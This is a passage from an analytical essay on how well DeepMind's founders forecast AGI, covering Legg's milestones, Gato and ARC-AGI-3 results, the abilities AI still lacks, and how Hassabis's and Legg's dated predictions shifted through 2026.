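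Ho and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, while the most capable models have been improving by about 0.55. So algorithms would account for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest. This split assumes, as they point out, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which was not true of the transformer. Some of the gain credited to algorithms would have been much smaller if companies had not also been increasing their compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that compute for the largest training runs has been growing by about 4.5 times a year.

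Kaplan gives algorithms more of the credit, writing in December 2026 that they had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. So models improved a great deal without much larger training runs than those of 2024. He didn't put a percentage on the contribution of algorithms, and his evidence comes from one company, which has an interest in appearing efficient. He also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with Hassabis's remark about the workbench, because a company can use relatively little compute for the final training run and a great deal to find out how to do it.

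Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects the balance to shift further. As AI systems take on more of the research into algorithms, he said, capabilities may grow faster even if training runs do not get much larger (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Legg's 2009 post described human researchers using faster and faster computers to look for the right algorithms. It did not account for AI systems doing some of this research, which would be a reason to expect AGI sooner than his assumptions imply.

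## Interim milestones and the abilities still missing

In 2011 Legg gave two checkpoints that don't depend on trends in hardware or algorithms. In his blog post of 31 December he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. In the LessWrong interview he described a game-playing machine that would be a sign that human-level AI was close.

### A proto-AGI by the end of 2019

Legg had in mind one system that would learn basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, with very little programmed in by hand. It also had to solve a range of simple problems, including some new to it. The table compares what existed at his deadline with Gato, the DeepMind system that people usually name as fulfilling his prediction.

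| Component | Separate systems at the end of 2019 | Gato (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Image classifiers that rivalled people at naming objects | Captions photographs and plays games from the screen |
| Sound | Neural networks that recognised and produced speech | None |
| Movement | A robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube | Stacks blocks with a robot arm |
| Language | GPT-2 | Simple conversation, often wrong |
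| New simple problems | Very weak | Some, mostly after extra training |

By 2019, researchers had built systems that learned versions of the first four abilities, and some of these versions were well beyond basic. Even the robot hand that OpenAI showed solving a Rubik's Cube that October had learned its finger movements in simulation, although a conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

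AI systems were poor at solving new problems. In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test of this ability, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that 913 teams entered the first public competition in 2020 and that the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles. The winning program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and hadn't learned how to solve the puzzles.

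Legg's deadline passed without a proto-AGI. Nobody had combined the necessary abilities in one system. The closest was probably MultiModel, a 2017 network that learned eight speech, image and text tasks at once but couldn't move anything.

### What Gato could do

Gato, released in May 2022, is a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). They first turned all the data into tokens. A piece of a word becomes a whole number below 32,000, the force on a robot's joint falls into one of 1,024 bins, each with its own number, and images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A conversation and a game of Pong both become sequences of tokens, and the network learns to predict the next token whenever that token is text or an action. When Gato is running, the context determines whether it types a reply, presses a button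 or moves an arm.

Reed and colleagues trained Gato to act by imitating recordings of specialist agents, most of which had learned a single environment by trial and error. It got more than half of the specialist's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, and at least the average human score on 23 Atari games. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks whose shapes it had never seen about as well as a network trained only for stacking. It was much less impressive in conversation, where its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or false.

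Gato doesn't meet Legg's description because none of the datasets that Reed and colleagues list contains sound, though people who cite it as confirmation tend not to mention this. Its successor in robotics, *RoboCat* (2023), didn't add sound either. DeepMind trained it largely by Gato's procedure, on 253 tasks with several kinds of robot arm, and it could learn a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. It controlled robots better than Gato but was a much narrower system. Gemini, DeepMind's family of general models, added sound from the end of 2023. DeepMind probably didn't combine all the abilities Legg listed until March 2025, when it announced Gemini Robotics, which adds control of robots to a Gemini model that can already process text, images and sound.

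Legg's first milestone therefore came about two and a half years late, or more than five years late if sound is required.

### Could somebody have built it in time?

One reader who revisited the prediction thought a team could have built a qualifying system in 2019 if it "had really tried", but that nobody was trying very hard. Good evidence supports this. Gato has fewer parameters than GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. It was trained in four days on 256 TPU v3 chips, which Google had announced in 2018. The transformer was two years old at Legg's deadline, and one network, MultiModel, had already shared most of its parameters across speech, images and text.

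However, the right ingredients are easier to see in hindsight. Reed and colleagues say that GPT-3, from 2020, was among their inspirations, and the agent whose block-stacking they copied dates from 2021. A team in 2019 would have had less reason to choose this design and fewer specialist agents to copy. The result would probably have been worse than Gato, though Legg asked only for basic abilities.

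The argument defends Legg's view of the technology well, since it was roughly ready when he expected, but not his forecast. He wrote that he expected "to see" a proto-AGI, so he was also predicting that researchers would choose to build one. As DeepMind's chief scientist, he was better placed than almost anyone to make them do so.

Gato took about 10.4 years instead of eight, or 30% longer. If human-level AI were proportionally as late, Legg's forecast would move from 2028 to late 2032. One milestone isn't enough to justify that correction, particularly as the excuse for Gato's delay no longer applies. Hardly anyone was trying to build a proto-AGI in 2019, but the largest technology companies are now trying to build AGI.

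### Games, and what transfer requires

The LessWrong interviewer asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Legg called the question difficult, but described a machine that could learn "a really wide range of games" from a stream of perceptual input and output, and "transfer understanding across games". At that point, he thought, "we'll be getting close".

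DeepMind spent much of the following decade on the first half of this. The Atari agent it published in 2015 learned 49 games from the screen's pixels and the score, and on 29 of them it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. But DeepMind trained a new network for every game, so nothing the agent learned in Pong could help it in Breakout, though both involve hitting a ball with a bat. In 2020, Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, again with separate training for each. Reed and colleagues stress the difference between using one design for all tasks and using one set of weights for all tasks, as Gato did.

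Sharing weights makes transfer possible but doesn't prove that it happens. To prove it, experimenters need to give the same practice on a new game to two copies of an agent, only one of which has played other games. If the experienced copy does better, the difference is due to transfer.

Reed and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The results were mixed:

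- When the task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, or to assemble parts with a simulated robot, the version with experience of everything did best.
- When it was to collect apples in a three-dimensional maze, experience of other mazes was already enough, but even a version that had seen only text and images had an advantage over a beginner.
- In Atari boxing, experience didn't help at all, and a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the others.

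Reed and colleagues suspect that boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. Another of their results also suggests that Gato's 500 other tasks taught it little about Atari. When they trained the same design on Atari alone, it reached human level on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. They kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they think a larger network might do better.

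Transfer was most obvious on the robot arm. In the training data, the robot always stacked the red block on the blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

DeepMind later moved on to commercial 3D games. Its agent SIMA (2024) watches the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. Versions trained on every game but one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as a version trained only on that game. SIMA 2 (November 2025) runs on Gemini and can apply what it learned about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. This is transfer in Legg's sense and from raw perception, but a person normally tells the agent what to do, and SIMA 2 was still weaker than human players.

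### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest recent test of unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. In each puzzle game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that the games were different from one another, they tested whether a single program could solve two of them and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

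People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in March the best AI models scored under 1%. The March and July figures below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| System, all 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
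|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. This surrounding software explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result, although Constantin (2026) credits it for the result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The software added 37 percentage points, but similar settings did far less for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raising its score on the public games from 13% to about 40% (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Astra scored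 higher than that without any adaptation.

Some harnesses give a model much more than a memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This took GPT-5.6 Sol to 95% on the public games with its weights unchanged, partly because the researchers reran the games it did badly on and kept the better score. People had supplied that method, but according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra then did something similar by itself, representing the game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

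A model that plays an unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people must be using something general that it learned in training, so these results show transfer in a broad sense. They don't show how much of that transfer comes from other games. Comparing a copy of Astra trained without any games to one trained with them would show this, but nobody has published that comparison. The scores also don't show whether playing ten of the puzzles makes a model better at the eleventh.

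OpenAI may have trained Astra on large numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that AI companies did this, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the tests' standard colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Such training would make a high score weaker evidence of general intelligence. It would still count towards Legg's milestone, because he described a system that learns from many games how to play new ones.

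The bigger problem with ARC-AGI-3 as a test of that milestone is that it demands little perception. Legg specified a perceptual stream, but the Foundation made its games turn-based and their screens simple in order to test reasoning instead. The SIMA agents cope with rich, moving images but don't play as well as people, while Astra plays better than people on a coloured grid. Each has met about half of the milestone, and no single system has yet demonstrated both halves. Someone willing to combine the two results could date the milestone to September 2026. Legg's five years would then end in September 2031, close to the updated median of his blog forecast, mid-2031.

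Even Gary Marcus called the Astra result "great and impressive," though he said it was no proof of AGI. Marcus (2026) argues in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that nobody knows how robust the ability to model new situations is. He expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Four missing abilities

Hassabis made a similar complaint before Astra existed. When Stebbings asked him in April where AI was behind, he named continual learning first, and later added memory, long-term planning and consistency.

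Without continual learning, a language model given instructions on Monday for filing a company's invoices needs them again on Friday. Training it further on invoices can damage its other knowledge, because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis said in *Demis Hassabis* that all the leading laboratories were working on how to add new learning to a system that had taken months to train, and that people "haven't quite figured out yet" how to do it.

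Most of this year's successes work around the problem. Neither Astra's adapted setup nor the software that Zeng and colleagues wrote changes the model's weights. Some ARC Prize contestants do change them, by briefly training a model on a puzzle's few examples before it answers. Faisal credits such adaptation, along with symbolic reasoning, for the 2026 results, when the best score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% to 91%. But learning that lasts for only one puzzle isn't much use for office work. *RoboCat* retained more, though it learned in rounds. It practised new tasks and generated data from them, which DeepMind used to train its next version.

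Of the four gaps, the one in memory has narrowed most visibly. Gato could take in 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration of a new task. Today's models have far longer context windows, but Hassabis called these "a bit brute force", because you "just put everything in them". In July, OpenAI gave an example of how better record-keeping can help. No leading model had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize's award for the best paper with a related idea, in which the model gets a complete record of what it has seen and done and searches it with code. These methods work well for a game that people can finish in about 20 minutes, but they are less likely to be enough for a job that lasts a year, which may be why Hassabis wants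 new types of memory and not just longer windows.

Hassabis said that current systems are "not very good" at planning over long periods, by which he meant "many years into the future". A teenager who wants to become a surgeon chooses school subjects for a job fifteen years away, then works out a new route after failing chemistry. Planning like this is hierarchical, because the distant goal determines the nearer ones, each with its own steps. The newest evidence covers much shorter periods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for the previous model. The site that published Faisal's article also reported in December that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that every business lost money, though plenty of human founders also lose money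 in their first three days. Nobody can yet test an AI system on a plan that lasts for years, since companies replace their models within months.

Hassabis thought consistency might be one of the biggest problems. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they do amazing things when a question comes in one form but can fail at "quite elementary things" when the wording changes slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, yet scored under 8% on puzzles that untrained people can solve. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is inconsistent too. It lost almost half its score when ARC Prize moved it from the adapted setup to the standard one, though the games were no harder.

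More capable models still have uneven abilities. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra in September as much better at understanding what users want. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. He found that most of the feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". User reactions are less rigorous evidence than benchmark scores, but they come from the kind of open-ended use in which Marcus expected trouble.

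### Where AI is ahead

Before giving Stebbings this list, Hassabis said that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas. Mathematics has since become the strongest example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI also has a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

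Legg expected AI to handle simple problems first, then games, and to reach human level a few years after that. A forecaster with only those two checkpoints would not have guessed that AI would help settle the most famous open problem in mathematics while it still had trouble following instructions.

The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation is plausible. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to tell whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions, especially when Lean is used to check the proofs. There is no such check for whether an assistant has understood what its user wanted, or whether a ten-year plan is sensible. If this explanation is right, the Riemann proof is evidence of enormous ability but only weak evidence of how soon the four gaps will close.

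The Foundation has quickly revised its view of that ability. In the spring it wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". By December, according to Faisal, its organisers accepted that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. They are now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which they hope to launch in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

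AI's strength in fields with exact checks, such as programming, could still help indirectly with the gaps. Hassabis told Axios in May that coding agents were making engineers "much more productive", which he called "soft self-improvement". Researchers trying to build a system that keeps learning can use such agents to test more ideas, even if the agents themselves retain nothing from one day to the next.

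## Whether DeepMind's leaders kept to the forecast

Hassabis's "Not really" covered sixteen years, and the three founders made enough public statements in that time to check it. Legg kept to 2028 until late November 2026. From 2024 onwards, Hassabis repeatedly gave 2030, but the range he put around it shifted by years, first later and then earlier. In 2016, when the company was six years old, he and Suleyman had both spoken of decades.

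The table lists dated statements made after 2011. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the fourth column shows that number added to the date he spoke.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Years implied | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Hassabis | Decades away | Mid-2030s or later | Human-level general intelligence |
| October 2016 | Suleyman | Decades away | Mid-2030s or later | AI replacing people at work on a large scale |
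| December 2016 | Suleyman | At least a couple of decades | 2036 or later | General AI |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "Just a few years", maybe a decade | Up to 2033 | Human-level AI |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 2028 (median) | AGI |
| February 2024 | Hassabis | On track for twenty years, possibly within a decade | 2030, or up to 2034 | AGI |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | AGI |
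| April 2025 | DeepMind safety paper | Plausible by 2030 | 2030 or earlier | AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | AGI |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 2028 (median) | Minimal AGI |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | "Very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 | All human cognitive capabilities |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | AGI |
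| July 2026 | Hassabis | "Only a few short years away" | No date | AGI |
| September 2026 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 2028 (median) | Minimal AGI |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All human cognitive capabilities |
| 25 November 2026 | Legg | Over 50%, then 65%, "before 2028" | 2027 or 2028 | Presumably minimal AGI |

### Decades away

In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for the website Edge, DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had been arguing for years that AI was "making rapid progress" and would make a lot more. Hassabis sounded more cautious in February 2016, a few weeks before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when he told the *Observer* that human-level general intelligence was still decades away.

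Suleyman, who ran the company's applied work, said much the same twice that autumn. In October he thought AI was decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale, according to Fortune (2016). Employers could take many years to reorganise their work around AGI after it existed, so this wasn't a forecast of when AGI would arrive. But in December, at a technology conference in London, he said general AI itself was at least a couple of decades away. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016) reports the remark but mistakenly gives him Hassabis's title.

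Suleyman's "at least a couple of decades" from December 2016 put AGI at the end of 2036 or later. The company's twenty-year plan, which started in 2010, would end in 2030, fourteen years away. His co-founder Legg's 2009 curve gave AGI only about a 9% chance of arriving after 2036.

Suleyman may never have shared Legg's forecast. He was responsible for getting AI into products, and somebody in that job sees every day how much the technology can't do. Hassabis is harder to explain, because he now describes the twenty-year estimate as something "we" predicted. He may have wanted to reassure people. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI could threaten humanity, and a company trying to build AGI had an interest in making it sound remote. That is a guess, and he may just have been speaking loosely. But "Not really" leaves something out whichever date he believed at the time.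 If he believed in 2030, he was giving newspaper readers a date several years later than his own, and if he believed what he told them, he had changed his mind by 2024.

### From a decade to three years

Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reports that in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis told an audience that human-level AI might be just a few years away, though it could take a decade. Both estimates were shorter than the thirteen years that would have remained if AGI had been twenty years off in 2016.

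Hassabis was calling the forecast "on track" well before Stebbings asked him about it. In February 2024 he told the *Hard Fork* podcast that DeepMind was on course to meet its twenty-year prediction from 2010, and that AGI could arrive within the next decade, according to Shortform's summary of the episode, *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (2024). He repeated the point on DeepMind's own podcast that August, adding that twenty-year projects usually stay twenty years away.

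His joke suggests checking whether a forecaster's predicted date changes over time. If a forecaster says in year $t$ that something is $r$ years away, the implied date is $t+r$. That date stays the same only if $r$ falls by one year every year. If the forecaster always answers "twenty years", the date moves a year later every year. If $r$ falls by more than a year each year, the forecaster has brought the date forward.

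The next table applies the test to Hassabis, using the middle of 2030 as the fixed date.

| When he spoke | Years left until mid-2030 | Years he gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.4 | Up to 10 |
| January 2025 | 5.5 | 3 to 5 |
| December 2025 | 4.6 | 5 to 10 |
| April 2026 | 4.2 | Up to 5 |
| May 2026 | 4.1 | About 3 to 5 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 | 2 to 3 |

Hassabis gave two ranges in 2025 that don't overlap. In January he said that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means January 2030 at the latest. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), he told Axios in December that it could still be five to ten years away, which means December 2030 at the earliest. People usually answer such questions with round ranges like these, so the change shouldn't be read too literally as a delay of several years during a year of fast progress. But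 a forecaster with a settled probability distribution would have chosen more consistent numbers.

After that, his dates quickly moved earlier. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the late end of his range moved about six years, from the end of 2035 to the autumn of 2029. The early end moved about two years, from late 2030 to late 2028. If he had kept to his December dates, he would have said "four to nine years" in October.

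Until the autumn, he kept fairly steadily to 2030, but its place in his range moved. It was at the late end in January 2025, the early end that December and the middle in May 2026. His answer to Stebbings therefore fairly describes the year he tended to name but poorly conveys the uncertainty around it, which matters more to anyone making plans. A government that heard "five to ten years" in December 2025 could reasonably have expected to have until the mid-2030s to prepare, but ten months later he was giving it until 2029.

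### Sorting out the 2026 statements

Hassabis gave his estimate of three to five years at Stanford in May, but press accounts commonly date it to June, which makes the sequence of his forecasts look more orderly than it was. In those accounts he goes from five years in April to about 2030 in May, three to five years in June and two to three in October. McDowell published the Stanford conversation on 18 June, but the interviewer, Jonathan Levin, mentioned that Hassabis had spoken of the "foothills of the singularity" at Google's May conference "earlier this week". The Stanford estimate also agrees with what Hassabis told Axios within days of that interview, which was that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible.

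At Stanford, Hassabis gave 2030, plus or minus a year, as his date for AGI. He didn't say "three to five years" there either, though 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes him as giving three to five years with an error of no more than a year. If he meant the middle of 2030, his forecast was about three to five years from May 2026. The report therefore has the right range, but it counts the "plus or minus" twice.

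Kanchwala is more careful. The *Wall Street Journal*'s October profile of Hassabis described his earlier window as three to five years, but Kanchwala points out that other outlets reported him giving longer ones at Davos and at a summit in India in February, so the exact trajectory "is disputed". The size of the October revision depends on which earlier window is used. Hassabis took off one or two years within a few months if the starting point is the *Journal*'s three to five years, but two years at one end and six at the other if it is his December forecast.

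In July, between these interviews, he wrote in an essay that AGI was "only a few short years away". That fits everything he said in 2026, so it doesn't help in choosing between the versions.

Hassabis doesn't seem to have reached the earlier date by loosening his definition of AGI. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) has a fuller account of the October interview, in which he stressed the word "general" and said that AGI would differ from today's models in thinking consistently and coming up with original ideas. He also brought up the Einstein test again. This is the same demanding standard he had used in April, so the earlier date is a real change in his forecast.

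### Legg's steady date

Legg easily passes the fixed-date test. In October 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg's Vision*, reported as "the next five years". In December 2025 *The Decoder* reported the time left as roughly two years, and in September 2026 Legg gave the *Financial Times* the same date and odds.

The test can't detect a change in the definition of the event, though. A forecaster can keep the same year for decades if his definition gradually becomes easier to meet. Legg started with "roughly human level" in 2009 and ended with minimal AGI, and he now expects full AGI three to six years after that. This left room for readers to misunderstand the forecast. Losey's article described AGI as "equal in every respect to human intelligence", and anyone who understood the 2028 forecast that way in 2023 would have found in 2025 that Legg's date for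 such AGI was in the early 2030s.

In Legg's defence, he had already told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. So he had settled on the easier milestone at least five years before the deadline, and "minimal AGI" was mostly a new name for it. Introducing the distinction in late 2027 would look much worse.

DeepMind as a company was more guarded. In its April 2025 safety paper, which Legg co-wrote, it said it was highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. These systems would match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. That is harder than minimal AGI, and "plausible" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%, so the paper neither supports Legg's 50% nor conflicts with it.

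Legg's repeated 50% also concealed some movement. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every remaining month, and that "by 2028" includes that year. His statements then imply these monthly chances:

| Statement | Chance of arrival per month |
|---|---|
| October 2023, 50% | 1.1% |
| December 2025, 50% | 1.9% |
| September 2026, 50% | 2.5% |
| November 2026, 65%, by the end of 2028 | 4.1% |
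| November 2026, 65%, by the end of 2027 | 7.6% |

The last two rows differ because "before 2028" can be read in two ways. On 25 November Legg first put the chance of AGI at over 50% and then at 65%, "before 2028". Strictly, that means by the end of 2027, thirteen months away, which would make AGI in any given month about three times as likely as he had thought in September. If he was only rewording his old deadline, the monthly chance rose by about 60%. Either is a large revision in ten weeks. Had he learned nothing in that time, his 50% should have dropped to 47% because less time remained.

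He also said he was about to consult someone tracking key metrics. The 65% was evidently a quick personal estimate that he expected to check, and he may well revise it again.

### Why the dates held for so long

The most flattering explanation is that the founders had a sound model and events matched it. Legg's record up to 2023 hardly requires another explanation. The 50% estimate he gave that autumn was almost exactly what his original curve still implied. He also gave Patel reasons based on current events. He thought that developers had just reached his old threshold of training on more than a lifetime's data, and that the remaining problems were all likely to be solved with "a number of years of research".

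He named two of those problems. One was episodic memory, which lets a person remember a particular event and learn from it immediately. The other was System 2 thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Within a year, OpenAI had released a model trained to reason at length before answering, and every large developer followed. Models still lack lasting memory. With one problem largely solved and the other open, Legg had a reasonable case for keeping to 50% in December 2025, even though two years had passed.

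Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, could produce the same steadiness for a worse reason. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%. Legg had had a forecast in mind since about 1999 and may likewise have adjusted it too little.

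An anchored forecaster and a well-informed one can give the same answers for years, and their answers differ only when a lot of evidence arrives at once, as it did in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, Legg told the *Financial Times* that month that AI capabilities were advancing extremely fast and that a proposal to slow the release of frontier models was worth considering. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two weeks earlier. Yet Legg gave the same 50% as in 2023, then raised it to 65% before the end of November. He seems to have kept a familiar number for slightly too long, though he may have wanted to see what Astra could do before reacting to it, and ten weeks is not a long delay.

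Public commitment also discourages forecasters from changing a number, because they have to explain the change. Legg had published his forecast and repeated it, and journalists had begun to praise him for never changing it. This pressure was probably weak for Legg, who did eventually change his number, in the direction that would make him look less prescient if AGI comes late. It may have been stronger for Hassabis, who was using the posts as evidence that his company had understood the technology from the start.

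Selective memory is at least as much of a concern with Hassabis. He gave the twenty-year account to *Hard Fork* fourteen years into that period, when AI was already widely discussed. People tend to remember estimates that turned out well and forget their doubts. Hassabis himself said at Stanford that DeepMind had planned for success from the beginning "even though it seemed very improbable" fifteen or twenty years ago. He may have meant that it seemed improbable to other people. If it seemed improbable to him, he and Legg can't both have expected AGI by about 2030, and the founders' plan was closer to a bet on an unlikely but valuable outcome than to a forecast.

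That reading fits the early history quite well. A company can sensibly work towards AGI in twenty years while thinking it has a one in ten chance of getting there, because the reward would be so large. Its founders might talk about a "twenty-year project" in the office and tell a newspaper that AGI was decades away, without contradicting themselves. Once the project goes well, people can easily misremember its planned length as a prediction.

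### Why both men brought their dates forward

In May, Hassabis gave reasons for becoming more confident. He told Axios that agents were "really happening now" and invited people to imagine them in another year. Axios also reports that he was increasingly sure the industry had found the right technical path. At Stanford he said that several things he had expected to be "a bit further out" were already here. That remark is hard to reconcile with "Not really", which he had said about six weeks earlier.

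Kanchwala and InternetUA quote his conclusion from the October revision, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but give no reason for the change. Other outlets supplied their own explanations. 24matins attributes his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents, citing his remarks in May. This is a sensible inference, since agents continued to improve over the summer. 澎湃新闻 connects the revision to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs, which had raised 2.1 billion dollars in May and planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year. This connection is much less convincing, because Isomorphic builds specialised systems for predicting how drugs bind to proteins and could succeed completely without bringing general intelligence any closer.

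The evidence could explain much of the change in Hassabis's and Legg's timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. He found that AI experts, the general public and professional-grade forecasters had all expected slower progress than occurred, as had he. An honest forecaster should shorten his timeline when most informed people have underestimated a trend, so it would be stranger if Hassabis and Legg had not changed theirs at all.

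But Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had mostly erred slightly the other way, predicting progress too early. He says a reader would have done well to take whatever they predicted for the next six months and expect it in six to eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion gives two to nine years, which puts the late end at 2035, where he had it in December. Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions and may not apply to a question as large as AGI, but it is still a reason not to treat the October window as more reliable than the one it replaced just because it is newer.

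Competition is a more complicated explanation, because it can change both when AGI arrives and what people say about it. Hassabis thinks it speeds up AGI's arrival. He told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred researchers to build AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best minds criticising each other's work and testing every step. AGI would then arrive "maybe 10 years later". But chatbots turned out to be worth a lot of money, and DeepMind ended up in what he called probably the most ferocious competitive environment there has ever been.

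This complicates the claim to be on track. If the founders assumed quiet laboratory research when they made their estimate, their own path would have led to AGI in about 2040, and the forecast is on track only because of a race that Hassabis regrets. If they expected a race, they may have already allowed for it in the estimate. Hassabis says he was very worried about a race ten and fifteen years ago, so he had at least considered the possibility. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had "maybe" sped things up a bit, but that much of it would have happened before long anyway, because several groups often reach the same idea at about the same time.

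The second effect is on what people say. The head of an AI company who announces a later date than his rivals may find it harder to recruit researchers or justify his spending on chips. This applied directly to Hassabis in April, but by October, when he gave his earliest date, he no longer ran DeepMind from day to day. His forecast became bolder even though his incentive to give an early date had, if anything, weakened, which counts somewhat against the idea that he was promoting the product.

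He is open about a different motive, making other people hurry. He told Axios that he had picked some of his terms because they were "a little bit provocative", and complained that his economist friends were not taking AGI seriously enough. He said at Stanford that society needed to hear the message "because we don't have long to prepare". By October he also had a specific policy to promote. InternetUA reports that the DeepMind Institute was backing his proposal for independent tests of the most powerful models thirty days before release, which might become a condition for selling them in the United States.

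Hassabis wants governments to act, which gives him a reason to name an early date, so listeners can reasonably discount it a little. He admitted to choosing provocative words, but the example he was discussing was "singularity", not 2030, and he had just criticised other AI leaders for being too certain. Kanchwala also quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He would probably not have said that if he were exaggerating the urgency in order to get rules passed quickly, because opponents of those rules could quote it.

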